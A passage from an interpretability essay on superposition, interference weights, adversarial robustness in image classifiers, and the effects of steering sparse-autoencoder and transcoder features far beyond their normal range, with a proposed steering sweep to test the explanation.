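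The evidence from larger models is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. In a model that sorted images into 10 classes, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and fell to 0.16 when it had 10.

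However, the models with 10 dimensions were hardly more robust. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% with the narrowest layer to 13.8% with the widest, while accuracy on normal images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Interference between classes shaped the attacks in the narrow models, but removing most of it left other weaknesses, possibly including interference in earlier layers. Stevinson's team conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

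Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. There is no direct way to measure superposition in such models, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed activations from the more robust versions better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't test whether reducing superposition makes a model more robust, because nobody knows how to change superposition in a real model without changing anything else.

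In the last stage of the network, normal images activated 126 features on average. Images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many, while those altered by a weaker one-step attack activated 128. The increase under the multi-step attack is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features, but an autoencoder might also activate more features because the altered images produce activations unlike those in its training data.

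*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses the entropy of a network's autoencoder activations to estimate how many features the network effectively represents. It reports that adversarial training can increase this number while making the network more robust, so robust training does not always reduce superposition.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

Even where robust training reduces superposition, the reduction might not cause the robustness. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that the network first gives up features that are easy to attack, and then needs less superposition because it has fewer features to store.

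Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

The clean result depends heavily on the chosen attack size and feature values. The attack size was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature directly, without using overlaps. Elimadi notes that the outcome can depend on the ratio between strong and weak features, and leaves tests on real models to future work.

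If this explanation is right, the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis saw after robust training is weaker evidence that interference causes adversarial examples. Their experiments that varied superposition first, and the attacks that Stevinson's team predicted from overlaps, would still be equally strong evidence.

None of these experiments tests transcoder weights in a language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does, but it scores the weights only on ordinary text, and nobody has reported how its pruned model behaves on hostile inputs.

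### Steering a feature far above its normal range

Researchers steer a model by setting a feature to a chosen activation or by adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream. This multiplies all of the feature's outgoing weights, including those that are normally too weak to matter. If the rest of a target's input stays the same, a source with a positive weight switches the target on once its activation exceeds

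$$a_s^{*} = \frac{\theta_t - b_t - r_t - \sum_{i \ne s} a_i V_{it}}{V_{st}}.$$

For the chess feature and the legal-prose feature, this is $(3 - 0.2)/0.6$, or about 4.7. A researcher who doubles the chess feature's activation from 4 to 8 would also switch on the legal-prose feature.

The number of accidental targets can grow very quickly. The table uses the same random directions as before, with 10 million targets, a threshold of 0.6, and input only from the steered feature.

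| Activation of the steered feature | Targets switched on by chance weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 600 |
| 15 | 52,000 |
| 20 | 270,000 |

At an activation of 12, a real weight of 0.05 would switch on its target by itself, but so would about 6,900 chance weights. In most transformers, the growth should level off because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. Once the steering vector makes up most of the stream, increasing the steering factor changes little, and features that depend on other inputs may switch off.

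This account of steering is inferred from the weights and thresholds. It would fit the experiment by Che and Li, in which strong steering with an unknown-entity feature greatly increased refusals, while values within the feature's natural range had almost no effect. But the feature's real connections might also explain this result, if they needed strong steering to increase refusals.

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test in language models. The researchers looked for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small that had unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Steering with one feature of a pair moved the model's predictions towards tokens associated with the other, and the shift was larger when the directions overlapped more. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 small.

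They also put short passages of ordinary text before a prompt. When the passages were linked to overlapping features, location words appeared among Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's top 30 predictions in 20.8% of cases, compared with 18.2% for random passages and 33.8% for passages linked to locations themselves. For several other types of words, the overlaps found in the small models didn't clearly carry over to larger ones.

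These results show that overlap can affect a language model's output, but they don't isolate the effect of unused weights. Gong and colleagues chose pairs by the meaning of their descriptions and didn't check whether the features were ever active together. Language models judged 459,229 such pairs that the two small models shared, and at least one judge found a plausible indirect association in 27.7% of them. Steering along an overlapping direction can also change the output directly, without activating the other feature.

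### Testing the explanation with a sweep

A sweep of steering strengths could show whether unused weights are responsible:

1. Record the source's normal range of activation on a large sample of text, and list the targets that never fire with it. Leave out targets too rare for the sample to test.
2. Steer the source on a set of ordinary prompts, starting within its normal range and increasing the strength in small steps.
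3. At each step, run the transcoder again and note which listed targets switch on.
4. Subtract the source's direct contribution from each of these targets and apply the threshold again. If the target switches off, it needed the direct weight to fire.
5. Repeat the steering while holding these targets at zero, and see how much of the change in the model's output disappears.

If unused weights explain the effects of strong steering, few listed targets should fire while the source is within its normal range. More should fire when the source is above that range, near the activations the formula predicts, and holding those targets at zero should remove much of the added effect. If the effect remains, it probably comes from the source's usual connections or from general disruption. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help identify disruption.

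The transcoder's reconstruction error also needs checking at every step. A transcoder is trained on normal activations, so at high steering strengths its active features may not reflect what the original MLP is doing.

### Which weights to keep

A filtered graph is better for studying ordinary behaviour because it leaves out connections that have little effect there, but a researcher studying rare inputs, attacks or strong steering needs the full set of weights. The researcher can calculate any virtual weight from the encoder and decoder vectors when it is needed, without storing trillions of numbers. The biases and thresholds show how close each target feature is to firing.

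Investigating a single strange prompt is also manageable, because a token with 88 active features has fewer than 4,000 pairs to check. If an attack activated 2.8 times as many features, as in the last stage of ResNet18, the token would have about 30,000 pairs. Checking which inactive features are close to their thresholds takes more work, but a researcher can limit that search to features relevant to the failure.

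*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calls for methods that guarantee that researchers can safely ignore fine details of a network, or at least diagnose when they can. It proposes adapting tools from statistical physics, but this is a research agenda, not yet a working test. For now, anyone who publishes a filtered graph should state which text they used to filter it and keep the original dictionary, so that others can check the deleted connections on new inputs.
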